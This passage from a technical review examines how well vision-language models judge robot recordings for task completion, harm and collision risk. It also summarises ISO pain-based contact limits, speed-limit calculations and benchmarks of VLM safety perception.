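The form of the answer also had a large effect. When GPT-4V saw a good and a bad video of the same task together, it preferred the good one 96% of the time, even though its yes-or-no verdicts on single videos were no better than guessing. Its preferences were useful only when one video really was better. If both had the same fault, it always ranked one above the other. When Guan and colleagues paired a good video with its own mirror image, GPT-4V called the two equal less than 4% of the time and usually reported a nonexistent flaw in one of them.

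Wu, Zhang and Brandão (2026), in *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion*, also found that the format matters. They tested whether VLMs could choose a path that matched a user's request, such as staying away from a window or moving in a curve. For each of 558 problems in simulated homes, a planner generated 50 paths, and a clustering program reduced them to a few distinct ones. Wu and colleagues then presented these to the VLM in four ways:

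- *One image with every path*, drawn as trails of coloured dots. This worked best. Qwen2.5-VL chose correctly in 71.4% of the 126 problems in which a robot crossed a room.
- *A separate image for each path*, which the VLM scored on its own. This was less accurate, perhaps because the VLM did not apply the same standard from one image to the next.
- *One image with every path, after a description of the scene* that the VLM had written itself. The extra step did not improve accuracy.
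- *Rows of screenshots* showing the robot moving along each path. This was only slightly better than choosing at random, probably because each screenshot was so small.

Some problems offered only two routes, which makes the best result less impressive. With the same format, Qwen2.5-VL was right on 65.5% of the 432 problems that involved moving a robot arm. The VLMs often failed to identify the shortest or longest path, which ordinary planning software can calculate exactly, and sometimes chose a colour that none of the paths had. After fine-tuning on 98 examples, a smaller version of Qwen2.5-VL reached 75%, but on a test of only 28 problems. These models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may do better. A trail of dots shows only where a robot will go, so a judge could not use this format to determine whether the robot would pass someone too fast.

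### Rankings of risk that change between queries

The users in that study stated their preferences, but a robot may also need to judge, without being told, which motions people would consider risky. Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025) compared VLMs with 17 people on this question in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*. In each of two scenes, a set of shelves and a kitchen, the people and the VLMs identified the least and most risky of five possible paths for a cup.

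Chen and colleagues repeated the queries because a VLM's answers can vary. Two versions of ChatGPT 5 and two of Gemini 3 answered 26 times in total. Their answers matched people's choice of the least risky path 14 times and of the most risky path 11 times. Choosing at random among five paths would produce about five matches for each.

In the kitchen scene, 9 of 12 answers matched people's choice of the riskiest path, which led to a laptop. In the shelf scene, only 2 of 14 did. Asked three times about the shelves, the slower "Thinking" version of ChatGPT 5 named first the notepad, then the books, then the laptop as the riskiest destination for the cup. The faster version gave a consistent answer about the least risky path in the kitchen, but it differed from people's. It named the path to the coffee maker three times, while people chose the path to the fridge.

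The comparison was unequal because people watched complete videos and the VLMs saw only the first and last frame of each. Those frames show where the cup ends up but not what it passes on the way. The study is good evidence that a single VLM ranking can be unreliable, but because it used only two scenes, it is not good evidence of how often VLMs and people disagree in general.

Chen and colleagues also report that their own risk model agreed with people on all four choices, but their detailed results appear to contradict this for the shelves. The risk model rated the stationery shelf safest, but the marks they gave the VLMs imply that people chose the notepad shelf.

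### Harm in recordings of real robots

*RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent study from the group that produced FailBench, asked VLMs about both completion and harm in the same recordings. It used 2,301 recordings of real robots, collected from 23 sources. One-third contain at least one harmful event. Among the successful attempts, 39% involved harm, a retried step, or both.

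The definition of harm is broad. Minor harm includes bumping into something, dropping an object without damaging it, and spilling a little. Severe harm includes damage, a large spill, putting an object out of reach, and any contact the robot initiates with a person.

Eleven VLMs received the instruction, a list of subtasks and every camera view. The prompt included definitions of the types of harm, and the VLMs had to give the time and severity of each event. The table shows the five judges whose predicted quality scores were closest to the reference.

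| Judge | Completion, balanced accuracy | Harm severity, balanced accuracy | Reported harm events that were real | Real harm events that the judge reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.7% | 57.1% | 69.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 54.7% | 75.8% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 84.2% | 51.9% | 67.5% | 36.6% |
| Jev 1.14 | 80.0% | 42.9% | 41.7% | 39.5% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 76.9% | 46.5% | 41.1% | 40.2% |

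Severity has three levels (none, minor and severe), so guessing gives a balanced accuracy of about 33% instead of 50%. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly rated more than 93% of the harmless recordings but only 45 of the 132 that contained severe harm. Unlike GPT-4V in 2024, it seldom reported harm in harmless recordings. It missed much of the harm even though it was explicitly prompted to look for it, so prompts about progress cannot be the only reason recent judges are lenient.

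Claude Opus 5.5 correctly labelled 45 of the 132 severe cases, but it may have noticed more. Navasardyan and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model called severe harm minor, or if it placed an event more than three seconds from the correct time (or more than the gap between two frames, if that was longer). A system that only needed to stop and call a person could tolerate some of these errors. The model did worse on severe cases from ARMBench, where the damage includes packages coming open, labelling 9 of 48 correctly, compared with 36 of 84 from other sources.

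GPT-6.1 Sol drafted the correct labels, and people reviewed about half of the recordings. Where an automatic check had flagged a possible error, reviewers kept the original severity label 82% of the time. They made no changes to 90% of a random sample of 400 other recordings. The reviewers could see the draft labels, which may have made them more likely to agree. If they and GPT-6.1 Sol both missed a collision, a judge that reported it would get a lower score.

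These figures also can't be compared directly with GPT-4V's recall of 69%, because Guan and colleagues counted only the most important faults, used short videos that people had staged to show those faults, and did not require the critic to say when a fault occurred.

### Adding examples of bad behaviour

Tian and colleagues argue that judges overrate bad behaviour because they have seen too little of it. They tested this by adding examples of failure to GVL's prompt, which required no retraining.

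The first addition, written descriptions that a language model had summarised from the evaluators' comments on each task, made little or no difference. This fits the 2024 result with written narrations, since a model that already rates spilling as bad gains little from another sentence about it. Adding video frames of real failures improved agreement with people by about 8% on pick-and-place and on pushing and pulling, where mistakes such as a missed grasp are easy to see. It did not help with tool use.

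For the harder tasks, Tian and colleagues also gave GVL an example of a failed attempt with a score for each moment. RoboArena has no such scores, so they had GVL evaluate a pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that ranked the pair as a person had. They used the scores for the worse attempt as the example. This improved agreement with people by about 10% on pouring and tool use. In one video where the robot drops a wiper, GVL's score fell sharply at that moment only when the prompt included such an example.

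The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gains apply most clearly to developers who already have labelled failures of their own task. The improvement on a new task could be smaller. GVL also estimated the moment-by-moment scores itself, and the human preference confirmed only that their totals were in the right order.

Tian and colleagues argue that web footage of accidents and failures, though plentiful in VLMs' training data, is a poor substitute for robot recordings in which people have marked what deserves a low score. Their results support this view, since real footage helped where descriptions did not.

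In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a VLM to identify which of two images showed a task closer to completion. Some training pairs showed an earlier and a later moment of one successful attempt. Others showed the same moment in a successful and a failed attempt that started with the objects in the same arrangement, and for these they labelled the image from the successful attempt as better.

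On eight simulated kitchen tasks, the judge was 93.6% accurate when trained on both kinds of pair and 88.6% accurate when trained on successes alone. On test pairs that compared a success with a failure, training without failures reduced accuracy by 26%. Gemini 3, which had no training on these tasks, scored 54.7% overall. On six tasks absent from the training data, the judge trained with failures scored 74.0%.

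Sudhakar and colleagues also used the judges to choose motions for a real robot. In two tasks with Lego bricks, the robot succeeded in 16 and 8 of 50 attempts with the judge trained on failures, 12 and 6 with the judge trained only on successes, and 11 and 6 with no judge. The differences are in the expected direction but small enough to be due to chance.

Like RoboJev's labels, these labels record only whether an attempt succeeded, so a judge can't learn from them to penalize rough handling that still ends in success.

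A judge can also perform poorly despite being trained on many artificial examples. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes VLAC, whose developers constructed many negative and mismatched examples to teach it to recognise lost or stalled progress. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, VLAC-8B, a judge from the same family, scored most of the difficult failed attempts at least as high as a typical success.

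Tian and colleagues want recordings released, mainly of failures that already occur during testing and use. They also suggest recreating these failures in simulation, varying them, and using the results to improve the judge before the robot returns to work. RoboGrade already contains about 520 successful attempts with a visible fault (harm, a repeated try, or both), and its labels record these faults separately from completion.

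### How reliable people are as the reference

How much more examples will help depends on how accurately they are labeled, and people miss things too. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) asked 12 people to compare 36 pairs of videos in which a simulated robot moved a can. Every participant put either safety or efficiency first, but several found it hard to apply their criteria consistently. One initially thought it essential that the robot not knock a can over, but changed that priority after seeing it pick up a fallen can. Another did not notice a minor collision between the can and the table, and some became bored or tired.

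Better tools can reduce these problems. In a later experiment with 42 people, Lyu and colleagues found that an interface marking collisions and other key moments made people's choices more consistent and helped them notice details.

Navasardyan and colleagues found similar limits in people's judgments. Two people who independently compared 200 pairs of attempts agreed on 88% of them and sometimes overlooked a brief retry or harmful event. RoboArena's evaluators often rated two successful attempts as equal even though one included a retry or minor harm.

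People may also notice harm but give it little weight. For three tasks, one reviewer ranked 10 to 15 attempts from best to worst, and Navasardyan and colleagues compared this order with several scores using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Among successful attempts, the number of retries had a correlation of 0.78 with the reviewer's order, and severity of harm only 0.27. Robometer and RoboReward-8B each had a correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.73 and 0.41 when the ranking included failures. The sample is very small, but it suggests that these reward models mostly separate successes from failures and do little to rank the successes.

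Participants in the study by Lyu and colleagues also said they would have considered contact force if they had been given that information.

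## Measurements of injury, pain and discomfort near robots

Researchers have measured how much contact force volunteers can take before it starts to hurt. Safety standards use these measurements to limit how fast a robot may move near a person. The measurements also indicate what a learned judge would have to detect before its approval could mean that nobody was hurt.

### What the standards cover

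The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published the current edition of ISO 10218-2 in February 2025. It sets safety requirements for industrial robots installed for a particular job, while ISO 10218-1 covers the robot itself. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the 2011 edition did not address robots working alongside people. A 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066, set limits on force, pressure and speed for such work, and the 2025 edition includes most of its requirements.

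The new edition avoids the term "collaborative robot" because safety depends on the whole application, including what the robot carries. ISO contrasts a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, with a large, harmless box of paper tissues.

There are two main ways to protect someone who shares a robot's space. In *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot slows or stops as the person approaches. In *power and force limiting*, contact may happen, but the robot must not press or strike too hard. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that the contact limits are the same as in ISO/TS 15066. The limits now appear in an annex that provides guidance, not requirements.

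The standard applies to workplaces where everyone present is a working adult. It excludes household products, healthcare, and service robots that the public can approach, so a home robot that hands someone scissors falls outside it.

### How researchers measured pain

Whether a contact hurts depends on its total force, measured in newtons (N), its pressure, which is force divided by contact area, and its duration. In a *transient* contact, the robot strikes someone who can recoil, and the load lasts less than half a second. In a *clamping* contact, it presses part of the body against something fixed, such as a hand against a table. In ISO/TS 15066, the limits for transient contact are at least twice those for slow, sustained contact. Clamping and squeezing are the most common injuries from industrial robots, according to *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative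 robots*.

The limits are meant to keep contact below the onset of pain. Some of the pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study of 100 healthy adults, in which researchers pressed a probe against 29 places on the body. The limits for impacts and blunt contact come from older literature. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) describes these limits as preliminary.

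To provide better values, Behrens and colleagues tested 112 adults at 28 places on the body. They left out the neck muscle because impacts there might affect essential nerves. In the clamping tests, an operator turned a crank that pushed a probe into the body at one millimetre per second. When the pressure became slightly painful, the volunteer pressed a switch that released the probe. In the impact tests, the researchers swung a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms at the volunteer, a little faster each time, until the volunteer said "stop".

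The table gives some of the limits they propose for contact with a blunt surface. These are not ISO's own values. Ten newtons is roughly the weight of one kilogram.

| Part of the body | Clamping limit | Impact limit |
|---|---|---|
| Jaw muscle | 40 N | 70 N |
| Abdomen | 60 N | 90 N |
| Breastbone | 80 N | 110 N |
| Shoulder muscle | 100 N | 110 N |
| Forearm muscle | 100 N | 170 N |
| Back of the hand | 150 N | 250 N |
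| Pad of the forefinger | 150 N | 390 N |

Across the body, the impact limits for blunt contact averaged 1.8 times the clamping limits, so doubling the clamping limit to estimate the impact limit is a fair rule on average. On the shoulder muscle, however, doubling would allow almost twice the force that the impact tests support.

Each of these limits is the 75th percentile of pain thresholds for a workforce that is 70% male, so about three-quarters of that group would feel pain at the limit. The pressure limits that ISO/TS 15066 took from the Mainz study use the same percentile.

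Women had lower pain thresholds than men at many of the places tested. For blunt clamping on the breastbone, the statistical model fitted by Behrens and colleagues gives a median threshold of about 37 N for women and 70 N for men. Under this model, 93% of women and 61% of men would feel pain at the proposed limit of 80 N. These estimates are rough because they come from only 13 women and 28 men.

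The Mainz pressure limits may be too high for soft parts of the body. Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz procedure with 11 people and found that the Mainz 90th percentiles were nearly three times as high as theirs on average, and almost seven times as high for the abdomen (335 against 49 N per square centimetre). Applying 335 N per square centimetre over one square centimetre would take 335 N of force, yet the Mainz researchers reported a force threshold of 36 N for the abdomen. The sample was small, but an earlier study of 90 men found pressures much closer to the new ones.

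### Pain, bearable pain and injury

Pain can begin at loads well below those that cause injury. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the load that first causes pain. Their own tests injured nobody. They expect limits based on the onset of pain to make robots slow, and suggest discussing whether future standards should also consider slightly more severe effects.

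In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, Han, Park and colleagues (2022) clamped 29 parts of the body in 40 men in their twenties, and recorded when pain began and when each man could bear no more. Both thresholds varied considerably from one man to another. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, which tested impacts on 37 people, found that its results and those of earlier studies differed widely because the studies had used different contact conditions.

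A developer who labels recordings as "harmful" therefore has to decide whether that means pain, unbearable pain or injury, and for whom. The volunteers in these studies were healthy adults of working age, so the results provide little information about children or frail people.

### From a pain threshold to a speed limit

A robot can control its speed before a collision more easily than the force of the collision. Zanella and colleagues convert a force limit into a speed limit by modelling the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has an *effective mass* m_R, which is how heavy it seems at the point of contact. The body part has an effective mass m_H, and the spring constant k represents the stiffness of the skin and flesh.

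Suppose the robot arrives at speed v and the person is still. The tissue is under most strain when the robot and the body part are moving at the same speed. By then, the energy stored in the tissue is:

E = ½ · [m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)] · v²

A spring under force F stores F²/(2k). Setting the two energies equal, with F_max as the highest permitted force, gives the highest permitted speed:

v_max = F_max · √[(m_R + m_H) / (k m_R m_H)]

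ISO/TS 15066 gives a forearm an effective mass of 2 kg. That is more than its actual mass of about 1.4 kg, because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. For the robot, the specification adds half the mass of the moving parts to the mass of the load. A robot arm with 8 kg of moving parts and an empty gripper therefore counts as 4 kg. With an assumed stiffness of 40,000 N per metre and the proposed impact limit of 170 N, the result is:

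v_max = 170 × √[6 / (40,000 × 8)] ≈ 0.74 metres per second

If the forearm is against a table and cannot recoil, Zanella and colleagues treat m_H as infinite. With the clamping limit of 100 N, the permitted speed falls to 100/√(40,000 × 4), or 0.25 metres per second. A movement at 0.5 metres per second would be within the limit for a free arm but too fast for a trapped one.

A 2 kg load on the robot would lower the speed limit for the trapped arm from 0.25 to 0.20 metres per second. A narrow edge can lower the speed limit more. Behrens and colleagues propose a pressure limit of 140 N per square centimetre for semi-sharp impacts on the forearm. If an edge touches 0.6 square centimetres and the pressure is even, the permitted force is 84 N, and the speed limit for the free arm falls by about half.

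The robot's effective mass also changes with its pose and the direction of the collision. Zanella and colleagues warn that the simple rule often overestimates this mass, which slows the robot unnecessarily, but underestimates it in some poses, which makes the speed limit too high.

### Discomfort without contact

A robot can make someone uncomfortable without touching them. If an arm sweeps quickly past a person's face, the contact force is zero, so the movement stays within every limit in the table above.

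Pain experiments reveal little about this kind of discomfort. Behrens and colleagues had volunteers practise telling pain from discomfort, and gave them sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds to keep them from tensing up before an impact. So the volunteers could not see how fast or close the pendulum was, or which direction it was coming from.

Research has found that people are less comfortable when a robot moves faster or comes closer, and that they trust it more when its motion makes its intentions clear. *SafeHumanoid* (Mahmoud, Sam and colleagues, 2025) summarises these findings but does not give a speed or distance at which discomfort begins. Distance alone would be a poor test for a handover, because the robot has to come within reach. Approach direction probably matters partly because people can prepare for a robot they see coming.

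*Jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes, may also cause discomfort. Ogunwoye, Seyidov and colleagues (2026), in *JitterVLA*, explain that VLAs send target positions only a few times per second, with irregular delays, so a sensible plan can still produce abrupt motion. They replayed hand movements from 20 people through a simulated controller with an average delay of 200 milliseconds. Moving gradually between targets instead of jumping to each one reduced the 99th-percentile jerk from 615 to 106 metres per second cubed. It also increased the average tracking error from 9.9 to 11.9 centimetres, which could matter when a person is close.

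Ogunwoye and colleagues did not measure comfort, so their results do not show how much of this improvement people would notice. A comfort limit would also have to allow for differences between people. Behrens and colleagues note that emotional factors can change a person's pain threshold, and these factors may affect discomfort at least as much.

### What ordinary video reveals

The table shows what a judge could infer from one ordinary colour camera without a depth sensor. It assumes frequent frames, but many judges receive only a few per attempt.

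| Quantity | Do camera frames reveal it? | Better source |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force | No, apart from visible bending or denting | Force sensor |
| Contact pressure | No | Pressure-sensitive film |
| Transient or clamping contact | Partly; a trapped hand may be visible, but a brief touch can fall between frames | Force recorded over time |
| Part of the body at risk | Yes, if nothing blocks the view | Several cameras |
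| Robot's speed | Partly; the judge needs the scale and the time between frames | Joint sensors |
| Separation distance | Partly; depth is hard to judge from one view | Laser scanner or depth camera |
| Robot's effective mass | No; the pose is visible, but the masses of its parts are not | Model of the robot and joint sensors |
| Mass of the load | Partly; appearance allows a guess | Weighing the object |
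| Shape of the load | Mostly, but the gripper may hide an edge | Several cameras or a 3D model |
| Jerk | Only when it is severe | Accelerometer |
| Approach direction | Yes, if the robot and person are both in view | Several cameras or a laser scanner |
| Predictability | Partly; video shows the motion but not what the person expected | Asking the person |
| Pain or discomfort | Partly; the person may flinch | Asking the person |

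A VLM can make plausible guesses about an object from its appearance. In *Damage Risk Quantification for Robot Collisions Using Vision-Language Models*, Kiemel, Öztop and Asfour showed four VLMs 100 generated images of objects or substances about to hit a robot. They asked the models to rate the risk of damage to the robot and the object, but not the risk of injury to people. The images didn't indicate speed, so the ratings depended mainly on shape, apparent rigidity and estimated mass. The researchers suggest scaling the ratings by relative speed when it is known.

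Jerk is particularly hard to recover from video. With four successive positions x₁ to x₄, separated by a time Δt, an estimate is:

jerk ≈ (x₄ − 3x₃ + 3x₂ − x₁) / Δt³

At 30 frames per second, dividing by Δt³ multiplies any error in the positions by 27,000. Independent random errors of about one millimetre would typically change the estimate by around 120 metres per second cubed. The 99th-percentile jerk on the robot arm that Ogunwoye and colleagues tested was only 78 to 82. Smoothing the positions would reduce the error but could remove the brief jerks that the judge is meant to detect.

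Even the arm's own position log, with 125 readings per second, did not clearly distinguish gradual from stepped commands in the planned test. In a later session, an accelerometer on the arm recorded 3% to 14% less jerk with gradual commands in all six pairs of runs. This is modest evidence that a dedicated sensor helps, because the accelerometer was uncalibrated and the position log also showed less jerk with gradual commands in that session.

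### Dividing the work between sensors and a VLM

Some designs use sensors to measure distance and a VLM to interpret the scene. *GenerativeMPC* (Fernando, Altamirano Cabrera and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheeled robot with two arms and a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. When the LiDAR detects an obstacle within 1.5 metres, a VLM classifies it from a camera image. If the VLM reports a person or cannot identify the obstacle, the system switches to a cautious profile. Near a detected person, a governor lowers the speed limit of the robot's base from 0.25 to 0.10 metres per second.

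Fernando and colleagues calculate the minimum gap between the robot and a moving person as:

d = v_h t + v_r t + v_r²/(2a) + s

The person walks at v_h = 1.6 metres per second, and the robot moves at v_r = 0.10 metres per second. The system takes t = 0.16 seconds to react, the robot brakes at a = 0.5 metres per second squared, and the allowance for sensing errors is s = 0.10 metres. Before the system reacts, the person walks 0.256 metres and the robot moves 0.016 metres. The robot then travels another 0.010 metres while braking. With the allowance for sensing errors, the required gap is 0.382 metres, and two-thirds of it is the distance the person walks before the system reacts. For a stationary person, the required gap is only 0.126 metres.

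The robot kept the required distance from a stationary person in all five simulated and all five real trials. In simulation, it took about 45% longer to reach its goal than with the normal settings. There is much less evidence about moving people, and the researchers tested the arms' object handling only in simulation.

In this design, the robot keeps its normal speed limit if the VLM mistakes a person for a static object, even if the LiDAR measures the distance correctly. Fernando and colleagues do not report how often the VLM's labels are wrong. The VLM takes 3.5 seconds on average, during which someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 5.6 metres. The robot therefore needs a cautious default while it waits, but Fernando and colleagues do not say whether an obstacle counts as unidentified during that time. The speed limits are hard constraints, whereas the planner can trade distance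 from obstacles against other goals.

Mahmoud and colleagues apply a similar division to a humanoid robot's arms. A VLM describes the task, the object and whether a person is present, and the system retrieves stiffness and speed settings from the closest of 16 tested scenarios. If the match is poor or ambiguous, it uses conservative settings. The scenarios distinguish only between no person and a visible hand. None covers a face, although the proposed clamping limit for the jaw muscle is about a quarter of the limit for the back of the hand.

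Engineers can also add a *safety filter*, which Zanella and colleagues describe as a program that keeps a robot's commands within a limit while changing them as little as possible. The filter can enforce a speed limit on commands from any policy, but the right limit depends on which body part the robot might hit and whether that part could be trapped. A VLM or another perception system would have to supply that information. In the forearm example, mistaking a trapped arm for a free one would raise the limit from 0.25 to 0.74 metres per second, and the filter would then allow a painful collision.

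## Tests of whether judges see danger to people

A safety filter can enforce a speed limit on a robot, but something else has to detect that a person's arm is in the way or that the robot is already pressing on it. Researchers have tested whether VLMs can do this, using simulators and sensors to establish what happened. The labels in these tests record contact, distance or the presence of a hazard. None of the tests measured pain, so a light touch and a hard blow can receive the same label.

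### Recognising contact

*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) introduced TouchSafeBench, a set of 2,940 simulated episodes in which a robot and a person share a home. In half of them the robot follows a walking person, and in the other half both move objects around the same space. At every step, the simulator records whether the robot is touching the person or the surroundings, such as a wall or furniture.

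In the first task, the judges used three frames to classify the robot as safe, colliding with the surroundings or colliding with the person. In the second, they predicted whether either kind of collision was about to happen. The collision clips for this second task used frames from the last second before the robot hit the surroundings, or from 0.17 to 0.67 seconds before it hit the person. Each task had 450 clips, with 150 for each correct answer. The safe clips included near misses, in which the robot came within 1.5 metres of the person without touching them.

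Wang and colleagues scored the answers with *Macro-F1*. For each label, it combines precision P and recall R (the share of correct answers among the clips given that label, and among the clips that deserved it) into:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the three labels. A judge that always answered "safe" would be right a third of the time but have a Macro-F1 of only 17%. Its F1 would be 0.50 for "safe" (recall 1, precision 1/3) and 0 for each kind of collision.

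The table shows results with colour images. Of the two onboard cameras, one was on the robot's arm and one was on the person's head. The other two cameras filmed from nearby. The map showed the paths of the robot and the person from above.

| Judge | Views | Present state, Macro-F1 | Early warning, Macro-F1 | Near misses that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Two onboard cameras | 50.9% | 41.1% | 77.3% |
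| GPT-5.5 | All four cameras | 56.2% | 47.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Map from above | 37.3% | 50.7% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Two onboard cameras | 46.8% | 48.0% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | All four cameras | 51.2% | 48.9% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Map from above | 39.2% | 49.9% | 28.0% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | Two onboard cameras | 49.6% | 42.3% | 34.0% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | All four cameras | 46.3% | 40.8% | 34.0% |
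| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | Map from above | 24.2% | 39.6% | 6.0% |
| Human expert | Two onboard cameras | 58.3% | 59.9% | 46.9% |
| Human expert | All four cameras | 74.1% | 75.3% | 22.2% |

GPT-5.5 with all four cameras had the best score of any model on either task, at 56%. On the same task, the human expert scored 74% with all four cameras and 58% with only the onboard ones, so much of the difficulty lies in what the onboard cameras show. No camera covers the robot's whole body, and a light contact may leave no visible trace. The expert was one person who judged the two sets of views in a fixed order, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

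Averaged over the models and inputs, the judges correctly labelled only 39% of the clips in which the robot hit the person. Accuracy on these clips ranged from 15% to 63% across combinations of model and input. The average was 21% for collisions with the surroundings and 79% for near misses. The clips of human collisions were particularly hard because they contained only the frame of contact and the two frames before it, spanning less than a tenth of a second. That cannot be the whole explanation, since clips of the robot hitting the surroundings could show contact in all three frames and still had the lowest accuracy.

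The models' written reasoning suggests another cause. In one clip a wall fills the arm camera's view, but the model discounts it because the robot's body is behind the gripper. In others the model counts contact only if overlap or deformation is visible, and these images could not show either. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models detect the relevant objects but fail to relate them to the shape and position of the robot's body.

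Better prompt wording is unlikely to solve this. On 120 clips per task, three alternative prompts improved GPT-5.5's accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Repeating the same prompt changed the answer on roughly one clip in ten.

### Depth images and extra cameras

Replacing colour images with depth images, which record how far each point in the scene is from the camera, lowered GPT-5.5's Macro-F1 on the present state from 50.9% to 38.3%. With both, it scored 51.4%, about the same as with colour alone. Depth images shown in false colour helped GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro somewhat with early warning but made Gemini Robotics-ER worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 51.2% with them, the best early-warning score of any model.

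Wang and colleagues explain that something's distance from the camera differs from its distance from the robot. To convert one into the other, a judge has to know where the camera sits on the robot and how far the robot's body extends around it. The prompt gave the models only a sentence or two about this. A conventional program with the camera's position and a 3D model of the robot could do the conversion exactly, but the study did not include one for comparison.

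Extra cameras helped the two general models recognise contact with people. The F1 score for that label rose from 61.5% to 72.6% for GPT-5.5 and from 50.0% to 68.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini Robotics-ER did not improve, so a developer can't assume that more views will help a judge.

The map from above had the opposite effect. It greatly reduced false alarms on near misses but made the models worse at recognising contact, because a map doesn't show whether two dots close together are touching. A monitor would probably need both kinds of view.

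### Judging distance in real images

To check whether the simulator's artificial images had caused the errors, Wang and colleagues repeated the test on THÖR-MAGNI, a collection of recordings in which people walk around a real mobile robot. The images came from a camera on the person's head, and motion capture gave the true distances. Nobody touched the robot, so GPT-5.5 had to distinguish safe clips from near-collisions, defined as a distance of less than 1 metre.

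GPT-5.5 judged the present state correctly in 52% of 50 clips, where guessing would give 50%, and raised an alarm on 10 of the 12 near misses. The model also had to estimate the distance in each frame. Its final answer matched its estimates in 49 of the 50 clips, but those estimates correlated at only 0.24 with the true distances. In 6 of 20 frames where the robot was more than 2 metres away, GPT-5.5 placed it within 1 metre.

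This result identifies the fault more precisely than the simulation could, because it shows that GPT-5.5 badly misjudged distances but applied the rule to them correctly. The model did better, at 66%, when predicting an approach from frames half a second apart, perhaps because the robot visibly moved or appeared larger between frames. The replication tested one model on few clips, and none showed contact, so it cannot confirm that the models would miss real collisions.

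Smaller models also struggled with distance in a test that used single images. Rudas and Kuzmenko (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?*, hand-sorted 1,243 images from a mobile robot's camera into four levels of danger. The levels follow *proxemics*, the study of how much space people keep between themselves and others. "High" means a person is so close that a collision or discomfort is unavoidable unless the robot acts at once, and "minimum" means no risk.

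Rudas and Kuzmenko tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, InternVL3.5-4B and SmolVLM2-2.2B, which are small enough to run on a robot. Before extra training, the models' F1 scores, weighted by how common each danger level was, were between 0.21 and 0.23, below the 0.25 expected from random guessing. InternVL recognised 2.6% of the high-danger images, SmolVLM 1.6% and Qwen 40%. One version of Qwen reached 79% after training on 200 images with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. However, that version had very low precision, meaning many of its high-danger labels were wrong, and Rudas and Kuzmenko do not consider it ready to be used as a safety system.

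The models also had to draw a box around the person. The boxes overlapped the person's true position about as well when the model got the danger level wrong as when it got it right. A correct danger level is therefore weak evidence that the model found the person at risk.

The two studies would label some scenes differently. A robot that passes half a metre from someone without touching them is safe under TouchSafeBench's rules, but it could count as high danger under the proxemic rules, which include discomfort. Some of the "false alarms" on near misses might therefore be reasonable if the aim were to protect people's comfort, but misjudging the distance itself would still be an error.

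### Warnings that come in time

A judge that recognises a collision only once it has started may be too late to prevent an injury. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, tested whether VLMs could predict unsafe situations in 25 recordings of real robots. The recordings' 34,912 frames come from HuRoN, in which a robot moves among people indoors; CrowdBot, in which a robot moves through outdoor crowds; and a TIAGo robot from PAL Robotics.

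Readings from contact and distance sensors determined whether each frame was labelled safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. In HuRoN, for example, a frame was unsafe if the robot's bumper registered contact or a pedestrian was closer than 0.6 metres. About two-thirds of the unsafe frames came from the TIAGo recordings, where the label depended on the distance to any obstacle, so the study is only partly about people.

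Farooq and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, between 2 and 32 recent frames. In half of the 96 set-ups, the models also received readings of the robot's movement and its distance from obstacles.

The highest accuracy was 73.4%. Since 71.6% of the frames were safe, a program that always answered "safe" would have done almost as well. No set-up, even those with measured distances, recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames, or about 15 of 1,419. The prompt's wording may partly explain this, because it reserved "unsafe" for contact, extreme proximity or an unavoidable collision without saying how close was too close.

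A model that calls an unsafe frame "potentially unsafe" could still give a useful warning. Farooq and colleagues therefore also measured how long before each of 86 unsafe events the model first gave that answer. The minimum useful warning time is:

T_required = T_reaction + v/a + T_margin

Here v is the robot's speed and a is how quickly it can brake. If a robot moves at 1 metre per second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and needs half a second to react plus half a second of margin, the warning must come at least 2 seconds ahead. The researchers also limited how early a warning could come, varying the limit from 1 to 5 seconds before that minimum. With the 5-second limit, this robot's warning must come between 2 and 7 seconds before the event.

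Two InternVL set-ups gave some warning before 84 of the 86 events. A judge that called every frame potentially unsafe would have warned of all 86, so this figure means little without the timing. InternVL with two frames gave the highest number of useful warnings, with 19 inside the widest permitted window. Another 49 came too early, 11 came too late, and the model missed 7 events. An early warning might still help if the robot only slows down a little, but if it stops each time, it would spend much of its time waiting. The researchers used existing recordings, so they could not observe either response.

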